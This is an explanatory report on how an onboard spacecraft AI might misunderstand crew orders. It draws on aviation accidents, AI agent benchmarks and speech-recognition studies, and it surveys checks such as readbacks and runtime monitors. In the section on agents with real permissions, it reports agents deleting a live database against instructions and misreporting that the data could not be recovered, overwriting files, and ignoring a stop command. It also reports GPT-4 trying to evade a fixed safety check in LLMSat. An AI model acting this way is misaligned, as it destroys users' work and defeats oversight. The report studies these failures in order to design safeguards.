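On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same runway at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, in cloud so thick that the control tower could see neither. KLM 4805 was at one end, ready to take off, and Pan Am 1736 was still taxiing towards it.

A pilot needs two clearances to depart, one for the route to fly after leaving the ground and one to start the take-off. The KLM copilot told the tower that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for its clearance. The controller gave only the route clearance, but his message included the words "right turn after takeoff". The aircraft's brakes came off a second and a half after the copilot began reading the message back. The transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the end of his readback as "we're now (at takeoff)".

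The KLM first officer was describing an aircraft that had started to move. The controller, who had not cleared it for take-off, thought he meant it was in position and waiting. The controller answered "Okay", and about two seconds later told the crew to stand by for take-off until he called. At that moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions overlapped and produced a whistle in the KLM cockpit that made both hard to hear.

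The KLM flight engineer heard enough of the next exchange to ask whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was. The two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later, and 583 people died. When Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first played the tower's tape together, hardly any of them realised from the copilot's phrase that the KLM aircraft was taking off.

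The readback confirmed that the copilot had the route right, but it couldn't prevent a takeoff without permission because the captain didn't wait for the reply. A ship's AI could make the same mistake by starting to close a valve while it was still reading the order back.

The Pan Am crew also misunderstood an instruction. The controller told them to leave the runway at the third exit on the left. They weren't sure which one he meant, so they asked him to confirm that it was the third, and he counted "one, two, three". They still passed the exit he intended, perhaps because it required an awkwardly sharp turn and the next one was much easier. One of them wondered aloud where the controller had started counting. Their question had only confirmed the word "third", which everyone had already heard correctly. The exits had names, and saying "C-3" or "C-4" would have made clear which one he meant.

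Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), treated the captain's decision to take off without clearance as the fundamental cause and the language used as a contributing factor. The captain was close to the legal limit on his working hours, the weather was getting worse, and his seniority may have discouraged the other two in the cockpit from pressing their doubts. The report can't establish whether clearer wording would have prevented the crash.

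The Spanish investigators recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances and leaving time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. Standard radio phraseology now reserves "take-off" for giving or cancelling take-off clearance, and pilots and controllers say "departure" at other times. Spacecraft designers could similarly choose one word that authorises an action and have the AI treat anything said without it as discussion. The crew would lose a little freedom in how they speak, but only when a machine is about to move.

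### "Priority" and "emergency"

Avianca flight 52 ran out of fuel near New York on 25 January 1990 and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard. Because of bad weather, air traffic controllers had made it circle on three occasions, totaling 1 hour and 17 minutes. The first officer, who handled the radio, then told them, "I think we need priority." He said the aircraft could keep circling for about five more minutes. When they asked for his alternate airport, he named Boston but said the aircraft could no longer reach it, and added, "we run out of fuel now".

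The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces this message in *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991). A second controller was listening in so that he could arrange the next stage of the flight by telephone. He said later he had not heard the part about Boston. He told the next control centre only that the aircraft could hold for five more minutes, and left out the request for priority. The controllers took this to mean that the aircraft would have to leave for either New York or Boston in five minutes. They cleared it towards New York in less than a minute, and thought they had given the crew what it wanted.

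The crew had the same impression. In the cockpit one of them said, "They are giving us priority." But the next controller was treating the flight as routine and had already sent it round in a full circle to make room for other aircraft. Neither side checked with the other, because each had seen the other respond in a way that fitted its own understanding.

After a failed attempt to land, the captain ordered the first officer to tell the controllers that they were in an emergency. The first officer acknowledged a heading and added that they would try again and were running out of fuel, but he did not use the word "emergency". The captain repeated the order and asked whether he had passed it on. "Yes sir, I already advised him," the first officer replied. A controller then proposed taking the aircraft 15 miles out before turning it back, and asked whether that was fine given its fuel. The first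 officer said, "I guess so." The engines began to fail about six minutes later.

The captain gave his orders in Spanish and probably couldn't follow the English on the radio well enough to check what the first officer had sent. He sensibly asked for confirmation twice, but from a "yes" he could learn only that the first officer believed he had passed on the message. He would have learned far more from hearing the exact words repeated in Spanish. A crew that speaks to an AI will be in a similar position, since few astronauts could read its machine commands as it sends them.

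The crew had reason to say "priority". Boeing's bulletins advised crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that Boeing had trained the airline's instructors, who came away thinking that controllers treated "priority" and "emergency" as the same. Controllers said they would respond at once to "Mayday", "Pan, Pan, Pan" or "emergency", but "priority" did not require any specific response.

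At a hearing, the pilot Saul Pertuz accused the controllers of "demanding prescribed phrases and leaving the common sense out", *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (1990) reports. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and never declaring an emergency, but it also cited a lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel. Christopher Hart, an NTSB member, rejected the second point. In a dissent quoted in *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, he argued that suitable words already existed and that the pilots had failed to use them.

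A spacecraft's AI can accept both kinds of language, so its designers don't have to choose between them. One agreed word could always trigger the emergency response, while the system also checked everything else the crew said for signs of urgency. Pertuz's complaint is a good reason not to rely on the agreed word alone, since frightened people may not use it. But free-form language only gives a listener a chance to understand an unusual message. The experienced controllers heard a flight crew report that they were running out of fuel and still interpreted it as routine.

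Within a month of the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to brief all controllers on it and tell them to question any unclear message that might mean an emergency. The FAA did so, and also had its inspectors remind airlines that pilots must know the standard phrases. The NTSB then called for an international glossary, in which "emergency low fuel", for example, could mean that the aircraft would run out of fuel in 20 minutes. Such a definition gives the listener a deadline, which the words "priority" and "emergency" alone do not.

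### AI agents with real permissions

In all three cases, people misunderstood other people. Since 2025, there have also been public accounts of AI agents (language models that can run commands on a computer) doing damage after someone gave them an instruction. These agents were carrying out tasks, so in that respect they are more like a primary AI than the question-answering assistants in most space studies are.

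In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had clearly told it to make no further changes, but nothing in the system enforced that instruction. By his account, posted on X at the time, the agent ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

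The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On his Windows computer, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file, so each file took the same name as the one before and overwrote it. Leveson and Thomas describe this flaw in controllers that assume their earlier commands worked. Listing the contents of the destination folder after the first step would have exposed the error.

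Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a different failure in February 2026. She had asked an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software had to condense its record of the conversation to fit the model's limits. According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction to wait when the record was condensed, and it began deleting emails. It kept going when she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut it down.

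A human colleague might also forget an instruction, but would be unlikely to forget a job's only condition and remember the rest perfectly. An AI, however, has no legal limit on its working hours and no distinguished career that could intimidate its crewmates. The aviation cases are therefore a better guide to the checks a spacecraft needs than to the mistakes its AI will make. A long mission could push a standing order such as "never switch off both scrubbers" out of the conversation, so the order should also be kept elsewhere, for example in a separate runtime monitor that the model cannot edit.

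These three accounts are also much weaker evidence than the official reports. They come from the people affected, who posted them because they were striking, and no investigation board examined the systems. The agents' explanations add little, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action without a reliable record of what caused it. Lemkin's agent, for example, wrote that it had panicked. Lemkin recovered his data because a saved copy existed, but a crew cannot recover air that an AI has vented into space.

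## Software tests: unclear orders and unforeseen events

Researchers can measure an AI agent's error rate, which can't be calculated from accident records, by giving the agent the same job many times and changing only the wording. Their benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, use office work, programming and server maintenance rather than spacecraft. But the agents carry out orders, so the results are more relevant to a primary AI than scores on a spaceflight quiz would be.

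### Guessing which one

For *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues wrote 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting out-of-date files or restarting a service. They phrased each job in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and whether it hinted that a mistake could spread to shared systems. The correct action for a job was the same in every phrasing. A program scored each run by comparing the computer's state before and after, so the agent's own account of its work did not affect the score.

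When the instruction named one object exactly, 68 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", 9 per cent were fully correct, and in 75 per cent the agent acted on the wrong object. "The other one" in the scrubber order is the same kind of phrase. Vague wording about the action reduced the share of fully correct runs by less, from 51 to 29 per cent, because an agent that knew which object the user meant could often work out what to do with it.

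Hints of danger made almost no difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction suggested a contained setting, and in 64 per cent when it suggested a shared system where nobody could undo a mistake. The rule for deciding when to ask depends on both the vagueness of the instruction and the harm a mistake could do, but the agents became somewhat more cautious only as instructions got vaguer. The people in the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues showed a milder version of the same pattern. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object prompts an obvious question, "Which one?", whereas danger does not. Spacecraft designers would probably do better to require confirmation for certain commands than to rely on the model to detect the danger.

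How often an agent asked depended on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and decides what information it sees. In the same harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 2 per cent. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 per cent of runs in its maker's harness but 10.5 per cent in another. Engineers would therefore have to test a spacecraft's model and harness together, and repeat the tests after changing either.

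Ji and colleagues ran the agents with full authority and no confirmation prompts, which is how a primary AI would work. But two of their three models were small, and stronger models were already available.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 48 multi-step computer jobs. Each job had one complete version and six versions in which some information was ambiguous or missing. That information concerned the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. The table gives averages over five models and four harnesses.

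| What was unclear | Job finished (%) | Job finished within the limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Limits missing | 77.5 | 0.0 |

The zero in the last row is harsh and doesn't show carelessness, because the scoring program enforced limits that the agents had never been told about. But the agents finished these jobs as often as they did with complete instructions, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have noticed nothing wrong. On a spacecraft, a crew member might order the standby scrubber started without mentioning that a colleague is working inside it, and the AI would start it without difficulty.

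In three of the four harnesses, agents asked a question in only about one in ten of the runs with a gap, and in the fourth they asked in about one in four. Nobody replied, so a run that stopped to wait for an answer counted as unfinished. To estimate the effect of complete answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average on the complete version. This raised success with a missing goal from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent, but success with missing limits only from 0 to 3.2 per cent, because agents rarely asked about limits.

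The agents were also inconsistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best model on average on jobs where something was unclear, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40 per cent of them, but all three times on only 11 per cent. An astronaut who saw a loosely worded order work once in training would have learned little about whether it would work again.

### When someone answers

Agents can complete more tasks with missing details when they can ask about them. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted details from well-specified tasks and let agents question a simulated user, another language model that knew the missing details. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 of 100 incomplete tool-use tasks without asking and 78 when it could ask, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. This gain is more informative than the drop from the model's perfect score on the original tasks, which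 is partly a result of how the test was built. Pu and colleagues started from tasks that the model could already solve, and half of the incomplete versions were ones that agents had consistently failed in trial runs.

On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of runs and its score rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. Pu and colleagues used a language model to grade the questions, and it flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38 per cent of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked something. The most common fault across all the models was packing several questions into one, which would be even more awkward in speech than in writing.

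Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when a short note in its instructions described the user as waiting to help, but only 124 when the note described the user as very busy. The benefit from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points on a scale that gave partial credit. An astronaut who got tired of interruptions and told the AI to stop bothering the crew might similarly reduce the benefit of its questions without realizing it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask about everything or ask vague questions, so they trained a model to choose both when and what to ask.

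Pu and colleagues observed that a vague reference such as "the file" often leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas it may notice when the detail is left out entirely. AM-Bench seems to contradict this, because success there was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, but nobody answered the agents' questions. Assuming complete answers to those questions, estimated success was higher for jobs with a missing goal (36.6 per cent) than for jobs with an ambiguous one (31.6 per cent). An obvious gap is easier to repair, and the scrubber order is hard partly because it sounds complete.

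These tests probably make asking look more useful than it would be on a spacecraft. The simulated user always knew the missing detail, while Luca Parmitano was unsure where the water in his helmet was coming from and gave a worse answer after mission control questioned him. The researchers also chose the gaps. They mostly edited clear written instructions, and a tired person talking over a fan will leave out different things. (GPT-5.6 Sol even helped to draft the incomplete versions in AM-Bench, and was then one of the models tested on them.)

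Many of the original tasks came from public benchmarks, so they may have been in the models' training data. A model trained on the complete version of a task could reproduce the missing details, which would make it seem better at guessing than it is. It could not do this with a new order from an astronaut.

### Mishearing the order

The agents in these benchmarks read typed instructions, but a spacecraft's AI would first have to turn speech into text. Researchers measure the accuracy of this step by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

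Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling, of the German Aerospace Center, recorded German pilots speaking a mix of German and English in a cockpit simulator and in interviews (*Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription*, 2025). The largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 68 per cent on these recordings. Ignoring harmless differences, such as "Delta" for "D", lowered the rate to 52 per cent, and further training on pilots' speech reduced it to 26 per cent. Nareddy and colleagues still consider that too high for reliable use.

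Before the extra training, and with the harmless differences removed, the rate was 24 per cent for the interviews, 49 per cent when pilots were dealing with the aircraft's warning messages, and 65 per cent for landing briefings and checklists. The interviews also included aviation terms, so technical vocabulary can't fully explain the gap. Pilots at work talk over one another in a noisy cockpit, and astronauts handling a fault would probably do the same.

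Newer recognisers do much better on clear speech but can still do badly in other conditions. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them in October and November 2026 for *Beyond Word Error Rate*. On English read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4 and 7.3 per cent. On whispered English, the rates were 34.7 and 8.8 per cent. Those recordings came from a single speaker, but results were similarly split on whispers from 107 other people, where four systems lost between 7 and 31 per cent of the words and six lost under 2 per cent.

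An astronaut might well whisper to the AI while crewmates are asleep, and a transcript that lost the word "don't" would reverse the order.

Errors may originate outside the recogniser. When Mansoor and colleagues put a filter in front of Whisper to discard apparent silence, Whisper's error rate on whispered speech rose from 10 to 51 per cent. Language settings also caused errors. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and one version of Whisper lost the other language in 86 to 99 per cent of two-language recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33 and 46 per cent. Three other systems lost the other language in no more than 20 per cent of recordings, even with only English selected. Mansoor and colleagues made these recordings by joining separate clips, so the results don't show how the systems would handle an astronaut who switches language mid-sentence.

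There is less evidence on cabin noise. Mansoor and colleagues recorded some messages with a fan running but different messages in quiet, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the fan. Older results are mainly of historical interest. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), software recognised "open tool" ten times out of ten in quiet and seven out of ten against noise like that of a busy restaurant. It recognised "stop robot" every time in both conditions. *Automatic speech recognition for launch control center communication using recurrent neural networks* (2018) reports error rates of 31 to 53 per cent for ready-made systems on NASA launch controllers' speech, and 18 per cent for one that its developers had adapted to the controllers' abbreviations and word order.

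Engineers would need to test a speech recogniser on recordings from the actual cabin. The *Fearless Steps Challenge Phase-1 Evaluation Plan* (2022), written for a competition that used Apollo audio, lists cooling pumps and thruster firings among the background sounds, which changed during the mission. Word error rate treats all words alike, so a transcript that drops "please" gets the same score as one that drops "don't". A spacecraft test should therefore also count how often an error changes the command.

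### Software in charge of a simulated mission

A clear order can still be the wrong response to an unfamiliar fault. Researchers have tested several kinds of software on simulated missions, and the earlier ones are no longer current.

In 2018 the Texas company TRACLabs presented CASE, a system for running a base on another planet, and tested it on a simulated base. Engineers built CASE by hand rather than through machine learning. It had one layer to operate the equipment, one to carry out procedures and one to make plans, and people could talk to it through a dialogue system. Software of this kind can rearrange familiar steps when a familiar machine fails, and an engineer can trace why it produced a particular plan. But the planner relies on a human-written description of the base and its equipment. If that description omits how a fault spreads, for example from a power converter to both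 scrubbers it feeds, the planner has no basis for dealing with it.

In *LLMSat*, Maranto (2024) instead put a language model, GPT-4, in control of a probe orbiting Saturn's moon Enceladus in the video game Kerbal Space Program. The model received a written mission brief, then sent text commands to the probe's autopilot and instruments and read the responses. Maranto ran each of three missions five times.

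The model succeeded four times at taking one temperature reading from below 100 kilometres, but only twice when it had to take two readings from different orbits. In one failed run, it took a reading at 147 kilometres, although the altitude was in the data it had just received. In another, the probe escaped from the moon's gravity. The model succeeded less often as missions grew more complex. Maranto suggests that it either lost track of a long record or could not plan that far ahead.

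The third mission was impossible because it called for a surface sample and the software had no command for landing. The model was supposed to tell mission control this without wasting fuel, and it did so in three of the five runs. A fixed safety check blocked any course that went below 50 kilometres. The model tried to get around this check in every run, and in one it chose 51 kilometres instead and burned fuel on a descent it could not complete. The check held each time, which is a good reason to keep such limits outside the model.

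Maranto's test included no failures of the probe's equipment. The closest thing to an unforeseen fault was a small autopilot error that left the lowest point of the orbit at 100.2 kilometres instead of 99, which the model noticed and corrected. The model also worked out how to use unfamiliar commands by guessing their format and reading the error messages. This is useful as long as a wrong guess does nothing, but on a crewed ship a wrong guess might be a valid command to open a valve.

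In *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (March 2026), de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues tested how language models handle faults, but only as advisers. They wrote ten anomalies for uncrewed systems, including Mars satellites and buoys on a sea of Saturn's moon Titan. Each model received a description of the problem, the communication delay, the time available and a list of possible actions, then had to pick one action and state its confidence. Engineering calculations determined the right answers.

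Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in eight of the ten cases, Qwen3 in six and DeepSeek-V3 in five. With so few cases, only three decisions separate the best and worst models. Average confidence was 0.84 for right answers and 0.82 for wrong ones, so a crew could not have used confidence to tell which answers were right. In one case, the clocks on a swarm of tiny probes were drifting. Two models chose to correct them at once, with a confidence of 0.92, although the correction would take eight minutes and lose more scientific data than the drift.

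A rule of always choosing the most cautious action got all ten cases wrong. The researchers see this as evidence that the models add something beyond a safety-first rule. But because the most cautious action was never correct, the test can't show whether a model would choose it when caution is needed.

The models took 1.96 seconds to answer on average, just within the two seconds that the researchers allowed for a radiation-resistant onboard computer. However, the researchers accessed the models over the internet through a commercial service, so the result doesn't show how fast the same models would run on flight hardware.

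The test also left out diagnosis, the hardest part of handling an unanticipated anomaly. Someone had already described each problem and put the right response on the list of actions. When a crew member smells burning near a scrubber, an AI has to work out that the power converter is the cause before such a list can help.

### Can AI cope with the unprecedented?

In *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (Science News, July 2026), Tremper argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep travellers safe. Camp (2026) presents the same argument to investors in *Space tech*, writing that AI models are excellent with large amounts of data but struggle with unprecedented events, so human experts on the ground should guide them and make the final decisions. That would work for a spacecraft near Earth, but a crew travelling to Mars could not wait for the experts' answer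 in an emergency.

Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, takes the opposite view and questions whether the space industry is ready to let AI do so. Halliwell writes about satellite fleets that are becoming too large for people to manage. A fleet operator can lose one satellite and correct the software on the others, but a crew has only one spacecraft.

The rapid improvement of general models is a stronger reason for optimism. Maranto used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its failures in LLMSat are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Agents in AM-Bench finished 77 per cent of their jobs when the instructions were complete, and many of those jobs were more complicated than taking two temperature readings.

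In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete, but the two lowest when something was unclear. Evidently, getting better at well-defined jobs does not guarantee getting better at noticing what is missing. An unforeseen fault also leaves the AI with incomplete information, but in that case nobody has the complete information. AM-Bench is only indirect evidence about how models handle such faults, because a model that is bad at guessing what a person wants may still be good at working out why a machine has failed.

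None of the three spacecraft tests settles the dispute. CASE depended on what its engineers had described, LLMSat was not tested with broken equipment, and the models in the March study chose from a list that contained the right answer. A better test would give a current model control of a simulated ship, introduce a fault that the model's developers did not know about, and compare the result with that of a trained crew working alone. Maranto similarly recommends injecting a wide range of faults before any such system flies.

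Even then, a simulator can only produce faults that its programmers have made possible. A simulator built on what NASA knew before Parmitano's second spacewalk would not have included the water leak into his helmet. Tests on real equipment avoid part of this problem, because a real pump can fail in ways that nobody programmed. But they are slower and more expensive, and an AI would get far less practice from them.

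## Tests of ways to catch a misunderstood order

An AI that misreads some orders can still be safe if someone or something catches the mistakes in time. Before the AI acts, it can ask a question or repeat the order. A separate program can check each command before it reaches the machine. Afterwards, the crew or the ship's sensors may detect that something has gone wrong. Researchers have tested most of these methods on kitchen robots, air traffic recordings and simulated satellites, but not on crewed spacecraft.

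### Asking when more than one reading fits

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's record on orders whose meaning is already known to set the threshold at which it asks for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied the method to robots that plan with a language model.

Their program has the model write four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter. The program uses the probability the model gives each letter as a confidence score. This is fairer than comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on length.

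Suppose engineers have 99 past orders and know what the speaker meant by each. They score each order by subtracting the model's confidence in the correct reading from 1, so a high score marks an order that the model got badly wrong. For an error target of 5 per cent, they sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 0.80, any reading with a confidence of at least 0.20 passes. The system acts if exactly one reading passes, and otherwise asks the speaker.

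When both scrubbers are running, the model might give 0.66 to switching off the laboratory one, 0.27 to switching off the one by the sleeping quarters, and very little to anything else. Two readings pass, so the system asks which scrubber the crew member means. If only one scrubber were running, a single reading might get 0.93, and the system would go ahead.

The 5 per cent target works because, if the new order comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The correct reading passes if that score is among the lowest 95, so it has a 95 per cent chance of passing. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model often assigns low confidence to the correct reading, which loosens the threshold, lets more readings pass and produces more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was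 biased towards the letters D and E. In an office-kitchen test, its plans were right 87 per cent of the time, the same as with a better model, but it needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with the better model's 67 per cent.

They also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly described. The robot succeeded in 74 per cent of trials, just short of the 75 per cent target, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92 per cent of trials, which an astronaut would soon find tiresome. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reports that extra training to shorten the list of readings that pass reduced how often a robot needed help.

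The 5 per cent error rate is an average over all the sets of 99 orders that engineers might have collected. By the formula that Ren and colleagues use, about one set in a hundred would leave the real error rate above 11 per cent. They guarded against this with 400 examples and a stricter threshold. With 99 orders, the target error rate also can't go below 1 per cent. A target of 1 in 1,000, which might suit an order that could stop the only working scrubber, needs at least 999 orders. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) describes a detector that relies on 40 labelled requests, although it can ask about orders it fails to classify as well as those it classes as ambiguous.

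The method has done badly on harder orders. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested three versions of it on kitchen tasks that paired each vague order with a clear one, such as "a mug" and "a ceramic mug". Most of the time, a system either always asked for clarification or never did, whether the order was vague or clear. Telling the model to label its answer as certain or uncertain gave more accurate results in most of the tests. The models were old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small versions of Llama), so current ones may do better.

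Ivanova and colleagues also separate questions that only the user can answer from those that a sensible robot should answer itself. In the scrubber order, the AI may need to ask the crew which machine to switch off, but it should usually be able to work out the sequence from what it knows about the air supply.

Conformal prediction is weakest in an emergency. Its guarantee is an average, so if 95 of every 100 orders are routine and the system gets all of those right, it can misread the five urgent ones and still meet its target. In an unanticipated event the guarantee no longer holds, because the new orders don't resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A crew member who smells burning, for example, may use unfamiliar words about machines in unfamiliar states. The system would keep applying the same threshold, with no warning that the 5 per cent error limit was no longer guaranteed.

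Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers every question correctly.

### Repeating the order back

In air traffic control, the pilot repeats an instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. A crew member who hears an AI read back an order does the same job as the controller, so how well controllers catch mistakes gives a rough idea of how well crew members would.

Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, counted nine wrong readbacks in ten hours of recordings that contained 1,169 instructions, a rate of 0.77 per cent. Controllers failed to correct two of the nine. A 1993 study by Cardosi found an error rate of 0.76 per cent, with 11 per cent of the errors uncorrected. Because the 2017 sample contained only nine errors, the true share that controllers miss could be anywhere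 from about 3 to 60 per cent.

Busier controllers seem to miss more readback errors. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues) cites older studies in which controllers caught 90 per cent of these errors while flights were cruising, 63 per cent in control towers and 50 per cent on the approach to airports. *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) puts the share that controllers miss at 40 to 60 per cent.

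People do no better with a synthetic voice. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) cites a study in which listeners missed about half of the mistakes in a transcript that a computer read aloud at 200 words a minute. In another study, blind people, who have far more practice with such voices, spotted 42 per cent of the mistakes and sighted people 38 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

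Eight of the nine errors in Kansas City were wrong radio frequencies, which a controller can check digit by digit against the original instruction. A crew member who hears the scrubber order repeated has nothing so definite to check. The AI would do better to say what it plans to do: "I'll turn the scrubber by the sleeping quarters up to full power, then switch off the one in the laboratory." This reply names both machines, gives the sequence and shows that the AI has taken "take down" to mean switch off, so a crew member who meant something else can object. The aviation figures don't measure how much this would help, because pilots mostly repeat the controller's own values.

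Reading back every order would make readbacks less effective over time. If the AI misunderstands one order in 100, the crew hears 99 correct readbacks for each wrong one and gradually stops listening. People also stop reading an "Are you sure?" box that appears every time. Designers could require confirmation only for commands that are dangerous or hard to undo, and let the AI carry out orders such as turning down a fan without it.

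A program could also listen for mistakes. Helmke and colleagues tested one on 7.7 hours of recordings from Icelandic air traffic control. It caught 71 of 87 readback errors, or 82 per cent, but 67 per cent of its alarms were false. Because readback errors are rare, even a checker that judges 85 per cent of exchanges correctly would raise mostly false alarms. In 1,000 exchanges with 20 errors, it would make 150 wrong calls, and only about one alarm in eight would be real. Helmke and colleagues expect that controllers would start to ignore such a checker.

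Even when people supplied perfect transcripts, 58 per cent of the alarms were still false. When they also marked up what each message meant, the share fell to 18 per cent. This suggests that better speech recognition alone would not reduce false alarms enough to make an automatic checker tolerable on a spacecraft.

Checkers built on language models have scored higher, but on easier material. The system described in *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 91 per cent of 1,140 written exchanges correctly. Over 40 per cent of those exchanges contained faulty readbacks, which the researchers had made by altering correct ones. If only 2 per cent of exchanges contained an error, there would be 20 errors in every 1,000 exchanges, and a system with the same accuracy would sort about 90 of the 1,000 wrongly.

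In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 readbacks, 700 of them wrong. Six models without extra training or detailed guidance judged between 71 and 79 per cent correctly, which is hardly impressive when a program that called every readback wrong would score 70. Extra training raised the scores of three small models to between 93 and 95 per cent. The models were consistently worse at noticing a missing condition than a wrong number or the wrong aircraft. They might miss the difference between "climb to FL350 after RIVER" and "climb to FL350", although the second lets the pilot climb too early. The scrubber order contains a condition of this kind, "once the other one is drawing air", and the safety of the swap depends on it.

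Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a speech model to pick out the aircraft, the command and the value in each message, so that a program could compare the controller's instruction with the pilot's readback. The model got everything right in 21 of 56 test samples, though Chung blames many of the failures on inconsistent labels. Chung also cites an earlier comparison in which people judged readbacks with 95.6 per cent accuracy and an automatic system with 59.9 per cent.

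### Checks on the command itself

A spoken order becomes commands to particular valves and switches, and a program can check those commands without access to the spoken order. It can test a command's preconditions, which must be true before the command goes out. For example, the standby scrubber's casing must be closed before the scrubber starts. The program can also block any command that would put the ship into a forbidden state.

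Engineers might require the two scrubbers together to always clean at least as much air as one would at full power. If both are running at half power, this rule blocks the four of the eight readings that begin by switching one off. It allows the other four, and in two of those the AI switches off the wrong scrubber. The rule tests only whether the cabin has enough clean air, not which scrubber the crew member meant.

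Engineers write such rules in formal logic, a notation in which each statement has exactly one meaning, so that a program can test a whole plan against them. They can write the permanent rules by hand and have colleagues inspect them. A standing order that an astronaut gives by voice is harder, because software has to translate it first. Helmke and colleagues measured a roughly similar translation, from air traffic speech into a fixed format. Even with perfect transcripts of the Icelandic recordings, their software correctly extracted 94 per cent of controllers' commands and 88 per cent of pilots'. At first it had no rule for "on conversion", which meant that the pilot should change speed later in the flight, perhaps after twenty minutes. The software ignored those words, which left what looked like an order to change speed at once, and a formal check built on that translation would have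 enforced the wrong instruction.

A runtime monitor applies checks like these while the ship is operating. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* presents a mathematical argument, which he developed with Littlewood, for keeping the monitor simple. Engineers can examine a small program thoroughly enough to be, say, 90 per cent sure it has no faults. A monitor without faults enforces its rules in every situation, including those that confuse the AI. So if the AI issues one forbidden command in 1,000 orders, the chance that any given order results in a forbidden command getting past the monitor is at most 1 in 1,000 multiplied by the 10 per cent chance that the monitor is faulty, or 1 in 10,000.

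The argument covers only dangers that someone has written a rule for, and it depends on the monitor having correct information about the ship. Rushby calls for practical trials and warns that false alarms can be dangerous as well as annoying.

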